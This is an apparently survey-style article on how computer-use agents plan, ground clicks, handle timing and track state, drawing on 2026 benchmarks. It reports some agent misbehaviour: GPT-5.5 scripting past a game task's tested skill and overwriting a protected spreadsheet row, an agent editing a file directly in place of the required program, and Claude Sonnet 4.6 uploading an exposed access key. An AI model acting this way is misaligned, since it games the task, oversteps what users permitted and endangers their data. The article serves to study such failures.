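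Suppose a user asks for Monday's weather in Paris and Nice and Tuesday's weather in Nice. The search returns five actions: one city lookup, one date lookup and three forecasts. It includes only one city lookup because its model of the world records only that coordinates are available, not which city they belong to. During execution, a language model adds a lookup for Nice and another for Tuesday's date, making seven calls in total. Software checks each added call before it runs.

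Shrestha and colleagues measured the search program's contribution by replacing it with a language model that received the same goals, starting state and list of actions with their effects. The model had one chance to repair an invalid plan. The table gives the search program's lead over the model, in percentage points, on four tests of tool use.

| Language model | ToolSandbox | ComplexFuncBench | BFCL multi-turn | τ²-bench retail | Turns that ended with an invalid model-written plan |
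|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8 | 4.4 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.8 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4% |

With GPT-5 mini, only the ToolSandbox lead is clearly greater than zero. None of the three models was among the strongest when the study appeared in October 2026, so search might improve a leading model little or not at all on requests of this length.

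Invalid plans explain only part of search's lead, since search was still 9.8 points ahead on tasks where the language model never produced one. The widest gap was on ToolSandbox tasks in which one setting affects another. For example, a phone needs cellular service to send a message, and the agent can't turn cellular service on until low battery mode is off. With gpt-oss-20b, search scored 98.4 on these tasks and the model's own plans scored 70.7. Many of those plans passed the validity check but changed settings unnecessarily or in the wrong order.

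These tasks also roughly measure Kambhampati's distinction between knowing the rules and assembling them into a plan. An ordinary agent that chose one call at a time scored 62.8. When Shrestha and colleagues added the rules about settings to its instructions, it scored 79.6, which closed about half the gap to search. So much of the agent's shortfall came from not knowing the rules, and some came from not applying them in the right order. This evidence comes from one small model and a handful of handwritten rules.

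The same study suggests that more planning is not always better. ReWOO and LLMCompiler, two established designs that write out a plan before acting, did little to improve results when they used the same model as the ordinary agent. ReWOO scored within three points of the ordinary agent, and LLMCompiler scored 7 to 17 points lower on every benchmark except ToolSandbox.

### Predicting what an action will do

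Agents could easily avoid some mistakes if they could see the next screen before acting. In one *OS-MAP* task, an agent had to resize something on a video page. It first switched on theatre mode, which hid the controls it needed. Each action was possible when the agent took it, and the order looked harmless without knowing what theatre mode does.

A designer can try to supply that knowledge with an explicit world model. The agent first proposes several candidate actions. For each one, the world model predicts the next page, usually in words, and a scoring model rates how far the predicted page would advance the task. The agent takes the action with the best rating and compares the real page with its goal before repeating the process. In symbols:

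aₜ = argmaxₐ V(ô(a), I)

For each candidate action a, ô(a) is the predicted next observation, and V is that observation's score given the instruction I. "Argmax" selects the action with the highest score. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete only the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The agent could click the button that clears all browsing data, or search for "YouTube" on the history page. If the model predicts that the button would open a dialog for deleting everything, the scorer should prefer the search.

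The method depends on accurate predictions. An agent can look several steps ahead by using each predicted page as the starting point for the next prediction, but errors accumulate. If each prediction has an independent 80% chance of being right, three in a row will all be right only about half the time.

Neither BEAP-Agent nor Agent S2 has a separate predictor. BEAP-Agent explores alternatives by trying an action on the real computer and going back if the result is bad. This avoids a predictor's errors, but it works only when the agent can undo its actions. In both systems, any predictions about a click's effects stay inside the models that choose the click, and the systems' results cannot show how accurate those predictions are.

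In *MCP-Cosmos*, Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) gave agents a world model that predicts tools' replies and measured the effect. Like those in the weather example, these agents call tools by name. They do so through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside services. Each of the 24 tasks needs tools from two or three services. The baseline agent makes real calls one step at a time. The others first draft a whole sequence of calls, using the world model's predicted replies, and then run it. SPIRAL-Exec drafts by searching a tree of possible sequences, while the simpler ReAct-Plan-Exec drafts without that search.

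For each of two planning models, the table shows the baseline and the world-model agent with the highest overall score. Another language model assigned the scores on a 100-point scale.

| Planning model | World model | Task fulfilment | Accuracy of tool inputs | Overall score | Real calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 46.8 | 31.3 | 36.1 | 7.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-120b, SPIRAL-Exec | 32.8 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 2.4 |
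| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 66.6 | 52.4 | 56.6 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b, ReAct-Plan-Exec | 41.8 | 59.8 | 52.1 | 7.1 |

In every configuration that Ganapavarapu and Patel tried, adding a world model lowered task fulfilment, meaning that the agent did less of what the user had asked for. With the weaker planning model, adding one still raised the overall score because the agent chose tools better and gave them more accurate inputs. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent without a world model also had the best overall score.

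This experiment does not establish that prediction is unhelpful, because the agents also differed in whether they could revise their plans. The world-model agents committed to a complete sequence before making a real call, and to save money Ganapavarapu and Patel switched off the step that would have revised it after a failure. The baseline, which did not use simulation, could respond to every real result. BEAP-Agent's results without its Tracker suggest that a fixed plan can be a serious handicap by itself.

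Ganapavarapu and Patel argue that the original score does not account for the purpose of a world model, which is to avoid failed and wasted calls. They add a measure that rises when calls succeed and when agents make fewer of them. On the revised overall score, the best world-model agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 61.5, compared with 52.9 for the baseline. However, the added measure overrates agents that do little. One configuration received a perfect mark on it with an average of about 1.1 calls per task, although every task required at least two services.

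The weaker planning model, gpt-oss-120b, did best when it also simulated the tools' replies. Its predictions were good enough to improve its own choice of inputs, but it made them in a separate simulation step that the software imposed. A smaller model that other researchers had trained to simulate such tools did worse in most configurations. So a language model may have at least some of the knowledge a planner needs without fully using it when deciding step by step. A cleaner test would give both agents the same freedom to revise their plans and vary only the simulation.

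Without a world model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often sent several calls at once and made about 30 per task. It learned what the tools would return by calling them, which is sensible when a wrong call wastes only a fraction of a second. Ganapavarapu and Patel leave tools that write or destroy data to future work. Prediction should matter most for those tools, because an agent can't safely test a button that might erase the user's browsing history.

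## Finding the target and clicking it

Suppose an agent is editing a presentation and its planner outputs "click the slide transition icon". The screenshot is 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. The icon is a 24-pixel square near the right edge, spanning x = 1,880 to 1,904 and y = 300 to 324. Grounding succeeds if it produces any point inside that square.

Some models give positions on a fixed scale instead of in pixels. *GroundAnything* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose scale has 1,000 positions along each axis. An answer of (985, 288) corresponds to a pixel position of about (1,891, 311), which is inside the icon. The surrounding software converts the answer to pixels and sends the click. If it converts wrongly, the click misses even though the model found the icon. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) says that agents commonly confuse screenshot pixels with the units the operating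 system uses to position the pointer.

### Ways of grounding a step

Numbered boxes reduce grounding to choosing a number, but the agent cannot choose the transition icon if the software did not put a box around it.

The agent can also find the icon in the page's HTML or the accessibility tree. The icon's entry might describe a button called "Slide Transition" that is enabled and accepts a press. Software can then trigger the press directly, without moving the pointer, so the icon's size doesn't matter. But many programs supply trees that are incomplete, out of date or misleading. Drawing canvases, video timelines and remote desktops are often the worst cases.

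Predicting a point from the screenshot needs neither boxes nor a tree, but it leaves the model without a list of candidates.

Liu and colleagues' tool, Tactile, combines these methods. It uses the accessibility tree where it can, then text recognised in the screenshot, then visual prediction if neither helps. When they added it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share of Mac desktop tasks finished within 100 steps rose from 41.1% to 50.0%. The gain was 10 points where programs exposed useful accessibility data and 5.6 points where they did not. Tactile also makes the agent check the result of each action, so better grounding may account for only part of the gain. For three other agents, Liu and colleagues compared a single setting without Tactile with the best result on each task from three settings, two of which used Tactile. Those results are less reliable, because the best of three attempts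 would usually beat a single attempt even if Tactile had no effect.

### Measuring accuracy

To test grounding by itself, researchers give a model one screenshot and one instruction, and check whether the predicted point falls inside the rectangle around the target:

grounding accuracy = points inside their targets ÷ all points predicted

The ScreenSpot benchmarks use still screenshots, and no later step depends on the answer. The original, from 2024, has 1,272 instructions for phone, desktop and web screens, according to *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026). ScreenSpot-V2 is the same size and corrects errors in the original. ScreenSpot-Pro, from 2025, has 1,581 high-resolution examples from 23 professional applications, including computer-aided design (CAD) and scientific software.

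The table's scores for earlier models are from those collected in *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025), and its scores for the two 2026 models are from Yu and colleagues.

| Model | Year | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick | 2024 | 55.1% | 1.1% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 2024 | 85–87% | 18.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 87.6% | 27.7% |
| GTA1-32B | 2025 | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| GroundAnything | 2026 | 95.6% | 76.0% |
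| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | not given | 93.2% |

By 2025, models had little room left to improve on ScreenSpot-V2, but those that performed similarly on ordinary screens still got different scores on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests professional software. The best models have since improved greatly on professional software. Differences of a few points mean little because research teams use different prompts and image sizes.

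### Why small icons are harder

ScreenSpot-Pro divides its targets into text and icons. GTA1-32B hit 78.9% of the text targets but only 38.9% of the icons. In CAD programs, the figures were 70.1% and 31.3%.

A small icon may barely be visible to the model. If software shrinks a screenshot from 3,840 to 1,280 pixels wide before the model receives it, a 24-pixel icon becomes 8 pixels wide. Professional programs also pack their controls tightly, so a click that is off by a few pixels can land on the neighbouring button.

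Models find targets much more accurately when they zoom in on part of the screen before choosing a point. *MHVF* (2026) lists published results for several methods that do this. With them, OS-Atlas-7B scored between 31.0% and 49.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 18.9% in the table above. GPT-5.5 reached 87.9% with software that cropped the image in stages. Much of the early weakness therefore came from difficulty seeing small targets, which designers could reduce without retraining the model.

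Icons also require knowledge that text targets often do not. A button labelled "Transitions" contains the word in the instruction, but a model can identify an unlabelled icon only if it has learned what the symbol means. *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026) describes another method of closer inspection, which raised the open-weight model Qwen3-VL's accuracy on CAD icons from 14.1% to 40.6%. Some of the remaining misses may occur because the model lacks knowledge of the program, which is closer to a faulty world model than to poor aim.

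The wording of the instruction also affects accuracy. On OSWorld-G, a grounding benchmark built around the Linux desktop, GTA1-7B scored 55.1% with the original instructions and 67.7% with the refined ones. The same grounding model can therefore appear more or less accurate depending on how well the planner describes the target.

OSWorld-G also includes instructions whose targets are not on the screen, which a model should decline. GTA1-7B and GTA1-32B both scored zero on these, and the highest score in the comparison was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 38.9%. If an agent's plan calls for clicking something that isn't on the screen, a grounding model that always returns a point will make the agent click something else.

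### How grounding models learn

Training begins with a large collection of screenshots, each paired with an instruction and the target's position. For web and desktop screens, accessibility tools or software that reads HTML can supply the positions automatically, but a position can be wrong if an animation or rendering delay moved the element before the screenshot. To catch these errors, Savarese and colleagues ran a separate program that detects elements in each screenshot and draws boxes around them. They discarded an example if no detected box overlapped the recorded box by at least 0.3, measured as the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

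UGround and OS-Atlas were trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a known answer, here the exact centre of the target. Savarese and colleagues object to this approach because a click anywhere inside a button works equally well. Training still counts a prediction near the edge of a wide button as an error.

They trained GTA1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The model proposes several points for the same instruction, and each point earns a reward of 1 if it falls inside the target and 0 otherwise. The method then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

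Aₙ = (rₙ − r̄) ÷ s

Here rₙ is the reward for point n, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes points with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If two of eight points hit, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each hit and about −0.6 for each miss. If all eight hit or all eight miss, the model has no difference in reward to learn from.

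GTA1-7B scored 50.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 34.5% for the much larger UGround-72B. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the two models also differ in their starting points and training data. Savarese and colleagues started from existing screen-control models, including OpenCUA. The 32-billion-parameter version of OpenCUA scores 55.3% and GTA1-32B scores 63.6%, so the gain of about 8 points is probably a better guide to what the extra training added.

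Requiring the model to write out its reasoning before choosing a point lowered its ScreenSpot-Pro score from 50.1% to 46.9%. In another experiment, with phone tasks, reasoning hardly changed grounding accuracy but raised task success from 39% to 44%. In that experiment, the model also received the overall goal and a record of earlier steps, so the reasoning may have helped it decide what to do.

The later models in *GroundGUI* (2026) and *BiGrounder* (2026) combine both kinds of training, learning first from known answers and then from rewards. The model in *Seg2Click* (2026) marks the clickable pixels instead of giving a single point. Built on a small Qwen model, it scored 47.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 4.8 points more than an earlier system with the same base. *AutoGUIWorld* (2026) trains a model on software screens made by an image generator, which raised the model's ScreenSpot-Pro accuracy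 from 31.7% to 57.1%. Its accuracy on icons doubled to 32.9%, still less than half its accuracy on text.

### What small errors do to a long task

Imagine an agent whose plan is perfect and whose only fault is that it misses 5% of its clicks. If a task needs 30 clicks and a single miss ruins it, the chance of success is:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21%

Now suppose the agent notices and repairs half of its misses. Only 2.5% of clicks then do lasting damage, and the chance of success rises to:

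0.975³⁰ ≈ 47%

An agent can therefore fail most tasks of this length even if its planning is faultless. Repairing half the misses more than doubles its success rate, which is the same gain it would get from missing half as often.

Both calculations assume that misses are independent, but real misses probably cluster in programs with small or unfamiliar controls. At a 5% error rate, 100 tasks of 30 clicks each will produce 150 misses. About 79 tasks will contain at least one miss if the misses are independent, but only 15 will if the misses come in groups of ten, one group to a task. In that case, the agent will complete the other 85.

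Clustering also makes errors harder to correct. An agent that missed by a few pixels will probably hit the target on a second attempt, but one that doesn't recognise the icon may miss it repeatedly. In the GIMP run described earlier, the agent returned to menu positions that had already failed.

For similar reasons, a ScreenSpot-Pro score cannot be used directly in the formula. At GTA1-32B's accuracy of 63.6%, an agent would almost never make 30 correct clicks in a row. Yet with GPT-5 as its planner, GTA1-32B completed 63.4% of OSWorld-Verified tasks. Most of those tasks are short, many have easier targets, and an agent can often try again. GTA1-7B is 13.5 points less accurate than GTA1-32B on ScreenSpot-Pro, but with the same planner its task completion rate was only 2.4 points lower.

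### When the screen changes before the click

A click can also miss because the target has moved. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, the user asks the agent to select the Deluxe Suite at Le Meurice, a Paris hotel. An advertisement that drifts continuously around the screen covers part of the search results, and the agent has to close it before it can click on the hotel.

The agent takes a screenshot, locates the advertisement's Close button, and clicks there, but by then the advertisement has moved. In three consecutive screenshots it appears in the upper right, the lower left and the middle right. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the failure to the delay between looking and acting, and claims that more reasoning could not make up for it. That claim seems too strong, because the agent noted that "the popup keeps reappearing", which suggests it had not worked out that the pop-up was moving. An agent that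 understood the movement and its own delay might have aimed ahead of the button or looked for another route to the hotel page.

Only six of the benchmark's 108 tasks involve this kind of continuous movement, so it cannot explain most of the failures there. But ordinary computers do change while an agent is thinking. A page may finish loading and push a button down, or a login code may expire.

In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) test how such changes cause failures. They record when the screen changes, when the agent receives a new observation, when it commits to an action, and when the application receives that action. An agent may miss a brief change that happens between screenshots. It may use an old screenshot even though a newer one has arrived. A click may be correct when the agent commits to it but wrong when it lands, or it may arrive after the deadline. These failures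 can all happen with the same total response time.

The study has five small tasks: clicking a notification before it disappears, clicking a moving balloon, typing a code that expires, clicking a button that a banner displaces, and following a trading signal that reverses. Each task runs in three conditions:

- **Paused:** the screen waits while the agent decides.
- **Replay:** the agent receives the changing screens, but an answer that was right for the first screen still counts.
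- **Live:** the action must be right when the application receives it.

Agents had to pass the Paused version before taking the timing tests, so a failure in Live probably doesn't mean the agent is unable to do the basic task. Comparing Replay with Live shows whether the agent failed because the changing images confused it or because its answer was out of date by the time it gave it.

An agent using Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, clicked the notification in every Paused and Replay trial but in no Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification disappeared after 4. The results were the same when the balloon moved at 8 pixels per second. In those Live trials, the agent met the deadline, but its clicks were accurate only for the balloon's earlier position.

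Chen and Wang then compared three ways of handling a change that occurs while the model is deciding. The agent could keep its original action, restart the model with a new screenshot, or keep the decision and update only the click position or the code. The table gives successes out of 100 trials with Qwen3.8-27B.

| What changes | Keep | Restart | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
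| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner pushes the button down | 0 | not reported | 100 |

Restarting worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. But it made the model miss the slow balloon, which it had hit without restarting, because a second run more than doubled the response time. If one run takes about five seconds, a balloon moving at 2 pixels per second drifts about 10 pixels, which was evidently close enough for the original click to hit. After twice that time, it has drifted about 20 pixels, as far as the faster balloon drifts during a single run.

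Updating the position took about a millisecond and left the decision unchanged. In these trials, the agent had therefore chosen the right kind of action and failed only because its coordinates were outdated. In the trading task, however, correcting the click position could not help when a buy signal became a sell signal, because the decision itself was out of date.

Longer reasoning is a disadvantage in these conditions. Chen and Wang compared their controller, Chronotope, with an established agent, Agent S3. Agent S3 spent about half of its response time writing checks, analysis and plans, while Chronotope updates pending actions and generates much less text. With the same 27-billion-parameter model and an 8-second deadline, Chronotope succeeded in every trial and Agent S3 in none.

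These results show convincingly that correct decisions can fail because of timing, but not how often this happens in ordinary work. Chen and Wang designed the tasks around timing and ran every model on a single processor, so a faster service might meet deadlines that these agents missed. The update routines are also specific to each task. An agent on an unfamiliar website would need a general way to tell whether only the button had moved or the whole decision was out of date.

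### Why a failed click is hard to explain

After a failed click, the next screenshot may look identical to the last one. Liu and colleagues point out that a screenshot can show the word "Send" without showing whether it belongs to an enabled button, or which control has focus and will receive the next keystroke. They list possible causes of a failed step, including an outdated observation, the wrong choice of target, a coordinate error, misplaced focus, an application that did not respond, and a weak check of the result.

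If the next screenshot shows no change after an agent clicks the slide transition icon, the agent may have missed by a few pixels. The icon may instead be disabled because no slide is selected. In that case the click was accurate, but the plan left out a necessary step. The program may also be slow and open the transition panel a second after the screenshot. Clicking again makes sense after a miss, but it would do nothing if the icon is disabled and might close the panel if the program is slow.

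A researcher reviewing the screenshots faces the same uncertainty, and any count of grounding errors depends on how the researcher resolves it. The accessibility tree can settle some cases because it often records whether a control is enabled, selected or focused. Tactile saves this information along with the agent's chosen target, its action and the result of the check. A reviewer can then tell whether the icon was missing from the agent's input, whether the agent chose the wrong element, or whether the click worked and the agent failed to notice.

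## Tracking state and repairing errors

If an agent doesn't notice that its click worked, it bases its next decision on a false picture of the computer. State tracking means keeping that picture correct. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a direct flight for under €400 and add it to a shared calendar. The agent has to meet both conditions, remember the arrival time it found on the airline's site, know whether it has already paid, and notice if a colleague moves the meeting that the flight was for.

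The instruction is part of the agent's input at every step, so the agent can always consult the two conditions. The arrival time and the payment are in the history, which designers shorten, so the agent may lose them. The agent has no record of the colleague's change until it looks at the calendar.

The agent's own actions can also change something off-screen. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, points out that such a change can keep affecting later steps after the relevant visual evidence is no longer in the agent's history.

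Agents lose track even on short commands. *Are We There Yet?* (2026) tested them as aids for blind people using desktop programs. In 22.4% of the 2,148 attempts that achieved part of the task, the agent lost at least one of the user's requirements. For instance, when told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, agents sometimes changed only the font. A command that short takes up almost none of a model's input, so a long history cannot be the only reason agents lose track. Losing track of earlier events in the program accounted for 8.7% of 3,489 unsuccessful attempts.

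### A reimbursement claim in 493 steps

*OSWorld 2.0* follows one run of its reimbursement task from start to finish. The user attended the NeurIPS conference, gave a talk at Stanford, and wants to claim for registration, flights and accommodation. The reimbursement policy is open in a word processor, the receipts are in an email inbox, and the charges are in a bank account. The user gives no employee number and tells the agent to take personal details from an earlier claim.

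The agent opened the form for the new claim at step 290. By then it had been collecting information for most of the run.

| Information | Where the agent found it | Step | Steps until the agent opened the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account code for each type of expense | Policy document | 9 | 281 |
| San Diego stay, $1,230.62 | Email receipt | 97 | 193 |
| Menlo Park stay, $2,353.99 | Email receipt | 102 | 188 |
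| Employee number and cost centre | An earlier claim | 139 | 151 |
| Card charges for two flights and two stays | Bank website | 249 | 41 |

Some of these facts were easy to misread. The Menlo Park receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38 before the total the agent needs. Others, such as the account codes, were easy to read, but the agent had to remember them for hundreds of steps.

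The agent submitted the claim at step 492, with five expense lines and three supporting documents that it had assembled with a script. It scored 0.76 out of 1. The location for the daily allowance had discrepancies, and the supporting documents were missing a few images.

*OSWorld 2.0* attributes errors like these to many agents storing what they learn only in their own reasoning. The software compresses that reasoning, so exact details are lost before the agent needs them. This is a plausible explanation for this run, but it is unclear from the score whether the agent forgot the allowance rule or misread it. Either way, reopening the policy before submitting would have given the agent a chance to find the mistake.

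### A purchase order whose rules change

An agent can also be wrong despite remembering every fact correctly, because the facts have changed. In the purchase-order task, an accountant asks the agent to review several teams' purchase requests against a manager's rules and complete a form. The rules are in a team chat and cover budgets, permitted vendors, dates and exceptions. Direct messages clarify individual requests.

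New messages arrive while the agent is reading the old ones. One reverses an earlier decision and allows a camera for the marketing team as an exception. Another corrects two errors in the rules, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changing the approved hardware vendor to CenTech Solutions.

Suppose the agent has already rejected a $1,500 hardware item from CenTech and approved an $800 one from the old vendor. Both decisions were right under the old rules but are wrong under the new ones. Besides applying the new rules to the remaining requests, the agent has to work out which finished rows depended on the old rules and redo them.

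Three models failed this task in different ways. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases. Claude Opus 4.7 preserved the spreadsheet's structure but missed a late approval relating to Salesforce. MiniMax M3 found most of the early rules and some of the corrections, but missed the same approval, changed the protected row and included rejected requests. Only the missed approval and corrections are clearly failures to keep up with new chat messages, because overwriting a protected row would have been wrong even if no new messages had arrived.

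According to *OSWorld 2.0*, agents tend to treat incoming messages as irrelevant. Once they have built an early decision into their plan, they often fail to revise everything that depends on it when later evidence calls for it.

### What the failure analysis supports

*OSWorld 2.0* sorts agents' failures into five groups: missing or losing information, acting on an outdated screen, not knowing a specialised program or file type, failing to check results, and gradually losing details over a long task. It concludes that agents perform local actions well but do not maintain a coherent model of the whole task.

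To trace failures to their causes, the researchers tagged every task with the challenges it contains and then labelled the runs of three models:

- **Handled:** the agent reached the challenge and dealt with it.
- **Blocked:** the agent reached the challenge and failed because of it.
- **Untested:** the agent never reached the challenge, failed for an unrelated reason, or found a shortcut past it.

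The last label matters because an agent can pass a task without using the ability being tested. GPT-5.5 passed a task built around Chrome's dinosaur game by injecting a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The researchers labelled the run Untested because it did not show whether the agent could react to a moving screen by looking at screenshots.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports that all current agents are weak at recovering and maintaining hidden state, the facts a task depends on that neither the instruction nor the current screen shows. It describes the four hidden-state challenges as the lowest-scoring. The average partial scores do not bear that out:

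| Challenge | Hidden state? | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring unstated facts | Yes | 43 | 50.4% | 47.3% |
| Tracking many items | Yes | 43 | 52.5% | 50.6% |
| Resolving conflicting information | Yes | 39 | 48.0% | 51.4% |
| New information during the task | Yes | 10 | 45.1% | 46.2% |
| Combining several sources | No | 46 | 52.9% | 52.4% |
| Precise positioning | No | 45 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
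| Editing images, video, audio or 3D models | No | 30 | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Following a tutorial | No | 22 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| Asking the user | No | 6 | 52.0% | 43.1% |
| Moving screen elements | No | 6 | 36.1% | 57.8% |

Both models average about 49% over the whole benchmark and score close to that on the hidden-state challenges. Neither model scored lowest on those challenges. The researchers warn against inferring causes from raw scores, because the average task has 2.7 tags and a run can fail for reasons unrelated to a given tag. The warning is fair, but it means the claim about hidden state depends on the Handled and Blocked labels, which are based on judgements about why each run failed.

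A separate analysis covers how four models behaved. GPT-5.5 read a structured report of each run and assigned labels, which people then verified. A run could receive several labels.

| Label | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread or could not use the screen | 46% | 20% | 53% | 61% |
| Drifted from the goal or lost a constraint | 54% | 48% | 42% | 81% |
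| Repeated recovery attempts without progress | 91% | 56% | 81% | 95% |
| Stopped too early | 80% | 83% | 78% | 75% |
| Ran short of steps or time | 24% | 1% | 12% | 31% |
| Possible fault in the scoring or environment | 40% | 43% | 43% | 31% |

These figures support the conclusion that agents often lose constraints, but cast doubt on the claim that they perform local actions well. Three of the four models had trouble with the screen in about half of their runs or more. GPT-5.5 had less trouble, perhaps partly because it worked mainly through code and files and had fewer chances to misread the screen.

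The labels are also imprecise. "Stopped too early" includes finishing without enough checking, which could describe almost any failed run that ended before the step limit. GPT-5.5 left 94 tasks incomplete, and 90 of its runs have that label. The analysis uses only one run per model on each task, so we can't tell a model's habits from luck. GPT-5.5, one of the four models under review, assigned the labels after the runs and could see the scores. If the scoring or environment was at fault in up to 43% of a model's runs, the agent did not cause some of these failures.

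The researchers also found that recovery and repair together took less than 7% of every model's action budget. Opus 4.7 spent under 2% on recovery and about 3% on repair. These shares are low given that the agents failed most of their tasks and had many errors to repair. But more repair doesn't necessarily produce better results. MiniMax M3 spent the largest share on repair and still completed under 5% of tasks, and nearly all its runs contained repeated attempts that made no progress.

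Agents also struggle with short tasks. Of the tasks that take a skilled person less than 30 minutes, 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning that the average partial score across five models was below 30%. Only 11.1% were easy. The group probably contains only nine or 18 tasks, since its shares are all multiples of one ninth and only 25 of the 108 tasks take a person under 45 minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the difficulty to moving screens and to edited media that an agent has to check visually, which have little to do with memory.

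### Noticing a fault and going back

To verify its work, an agent must compare it with the right requirement and act on any mismatch. An agent can make the comparison and still not act on it. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload it to GitLab, a code-hosting site. It opened a file containing credentials and dismissed them as irrelevant. Later it read a script that contained an access key and uploaded the script anyway. Its final check was accurate but covered only whether the files had arrived. The run received full marks for the task, and only a separate safety check found the exposed key.

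Claude Opus 4.7 did better on a student visa application. The portal required proof of $18,000, but the user's bank certificate showed only $12,000. The agent stopped, asked the user for a new certificate, checked it, and then submitted the application. Weaker agents submitted the application without asking for a new certificate.

An agent that notices an error has to get back to a usable state, which is called backtracking. BEAP-Agent, described earlier, returns to a previous screen and tries another route. But restoring a screen is often imperfect, and the agent may not realise this and take a step that would have been reasonable on the screen it expected. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) gives the example of an agent that had to change all the text in a document to Times New Roman. After going back, it scrolled down to look for the font in a menu that it wrongly assumed was open. Another agent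 had to align the text in a slide. After the recovery, it clicked a visible alignment button without first selecting the text.

The longer an error goes uncorrected, the more later work may depend on it. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* offers a way to test whether this delay makes the error harder to repair. The researchers take a failed run, repair any unrelated mistakes so that only one original error remains, and replay the run to a chosen number of steps past that error. A second agent then takes over, with the recorded history presented as its own. The researchers know what went wrong and how long ago, and they can vary the delay, which they could not do by labeling finished runs.

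### Keeping the record outside the model

Agents lose facts in a long message history, so some designers store those facts elsewhere. The agent in *StateAct* (2026) has a checklist outside its message history. The software adds the checklist to the model's input at every turn, so compressing the history cannot remove it. Before the agent can finish, a separate check inspects the saved data without reading the agent's account of its work. In a calendar task, this check found only 8 of 14 events in the calendar, although a downloaded file contained all 14. The check reliably catches such missing items, but not every type of error.

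*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested agents on 40 phone tasks with and without memory. Agents were essentially unusable without short-term memory of the current task. Agent S2 also has a long-term memory of tips and shortcuts from earlier sessions. Removing that reduced the number of tasks it completed at least once in three attempts from 18 to 10 of the 40. *Mem-W* (2026) likewise found that the two types of memory complement each other.

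A memory made of text summaries is compact but can omit visual details the agent needs later. *MementoGUI* (2026) compared such summaries with a memory that also stores selected image regions and is trained to select what to keep. On GUI-Odyssey, a benchmark of phone navigation, the fuller memory raised one model's score from 62.2 to 67.7 and another's from 45.5 to 48.3. About two points of each gain came from the training, before images were added.

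A stored fact helps only if it reaches the model when it is relevant. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a second agent that maintains a memory bank and decides when to remind the agent doing the task. Maintaining the bank helped but was not enough by itself, and advice given without a bank was unreliable. Showing the whole bank at every step was competitive in some tests but gave less balanced results.

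*What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?* (2026) makes a similar case against memory as passive storage. Its test gives an agent a list of nearly identical entries, and the agent must act on all the entries that match the instruction and no others. A record of everything the agent has seen would contain many similar values, some out of date, and the agent would still have to work out from it which entries remained. The proposed memory stores the current state of the work, and training rewards the agent for using it only when doing so improves the outcome.

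*LongHorizon-Harness* separates the record from the work more strictly by dividing each round of a task among three roles. The same model normally fills all three.

1. **The manager** maintains a record of requirements, files produced and facts discovered, each marked as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted. It cannot see or touch the computer. It chooses one subtask and sets the conditions for accepting it.
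2. **The executor** starts with a fresh context, carries out the subtask and reports what it did. The harness then discards its history.
3. **The auditor** inspects the computer without permission to change anything relevant to the task. The manager marks an item as completed only if the auditor found evidence for it.

In one comparison, an agent had to use Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, to collect evidence about a video connection. The ordinary agent recognised that a dialog had stopped responding, but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps and scored 0.59. With the harness, the record listed the failed dialog and the evidence still missing. Later executors went straight to the missing evidence, and the run scored 0.92.

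The auditor can also catch work that looks finished but isn't. In a task about heading styles, the ordinary agent edited the document file directly and stopped once the headings looked right. It scored zero because the task required using LibreOffice. With the harness, the executor used LibreOffice's menus, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings in the underlying file, and the run scored 0.89.

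### Memory or added tools?

The researchers tested the harness on three benchmarks. WeaveBench requires agents to combine the screen with shell commands, and Terminal-Bench uses shell commands alone.

| Benchmark | Model | Without the harness | With the harness | Difference in tools | Tokens used with the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, all 108 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | Adds direct shell commands | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
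| OSWorld 2.0, 34 tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Adds direct shell commands | Not given |
| WeaveBench, 114 tasks | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | Little or none | 2.3 times as many |
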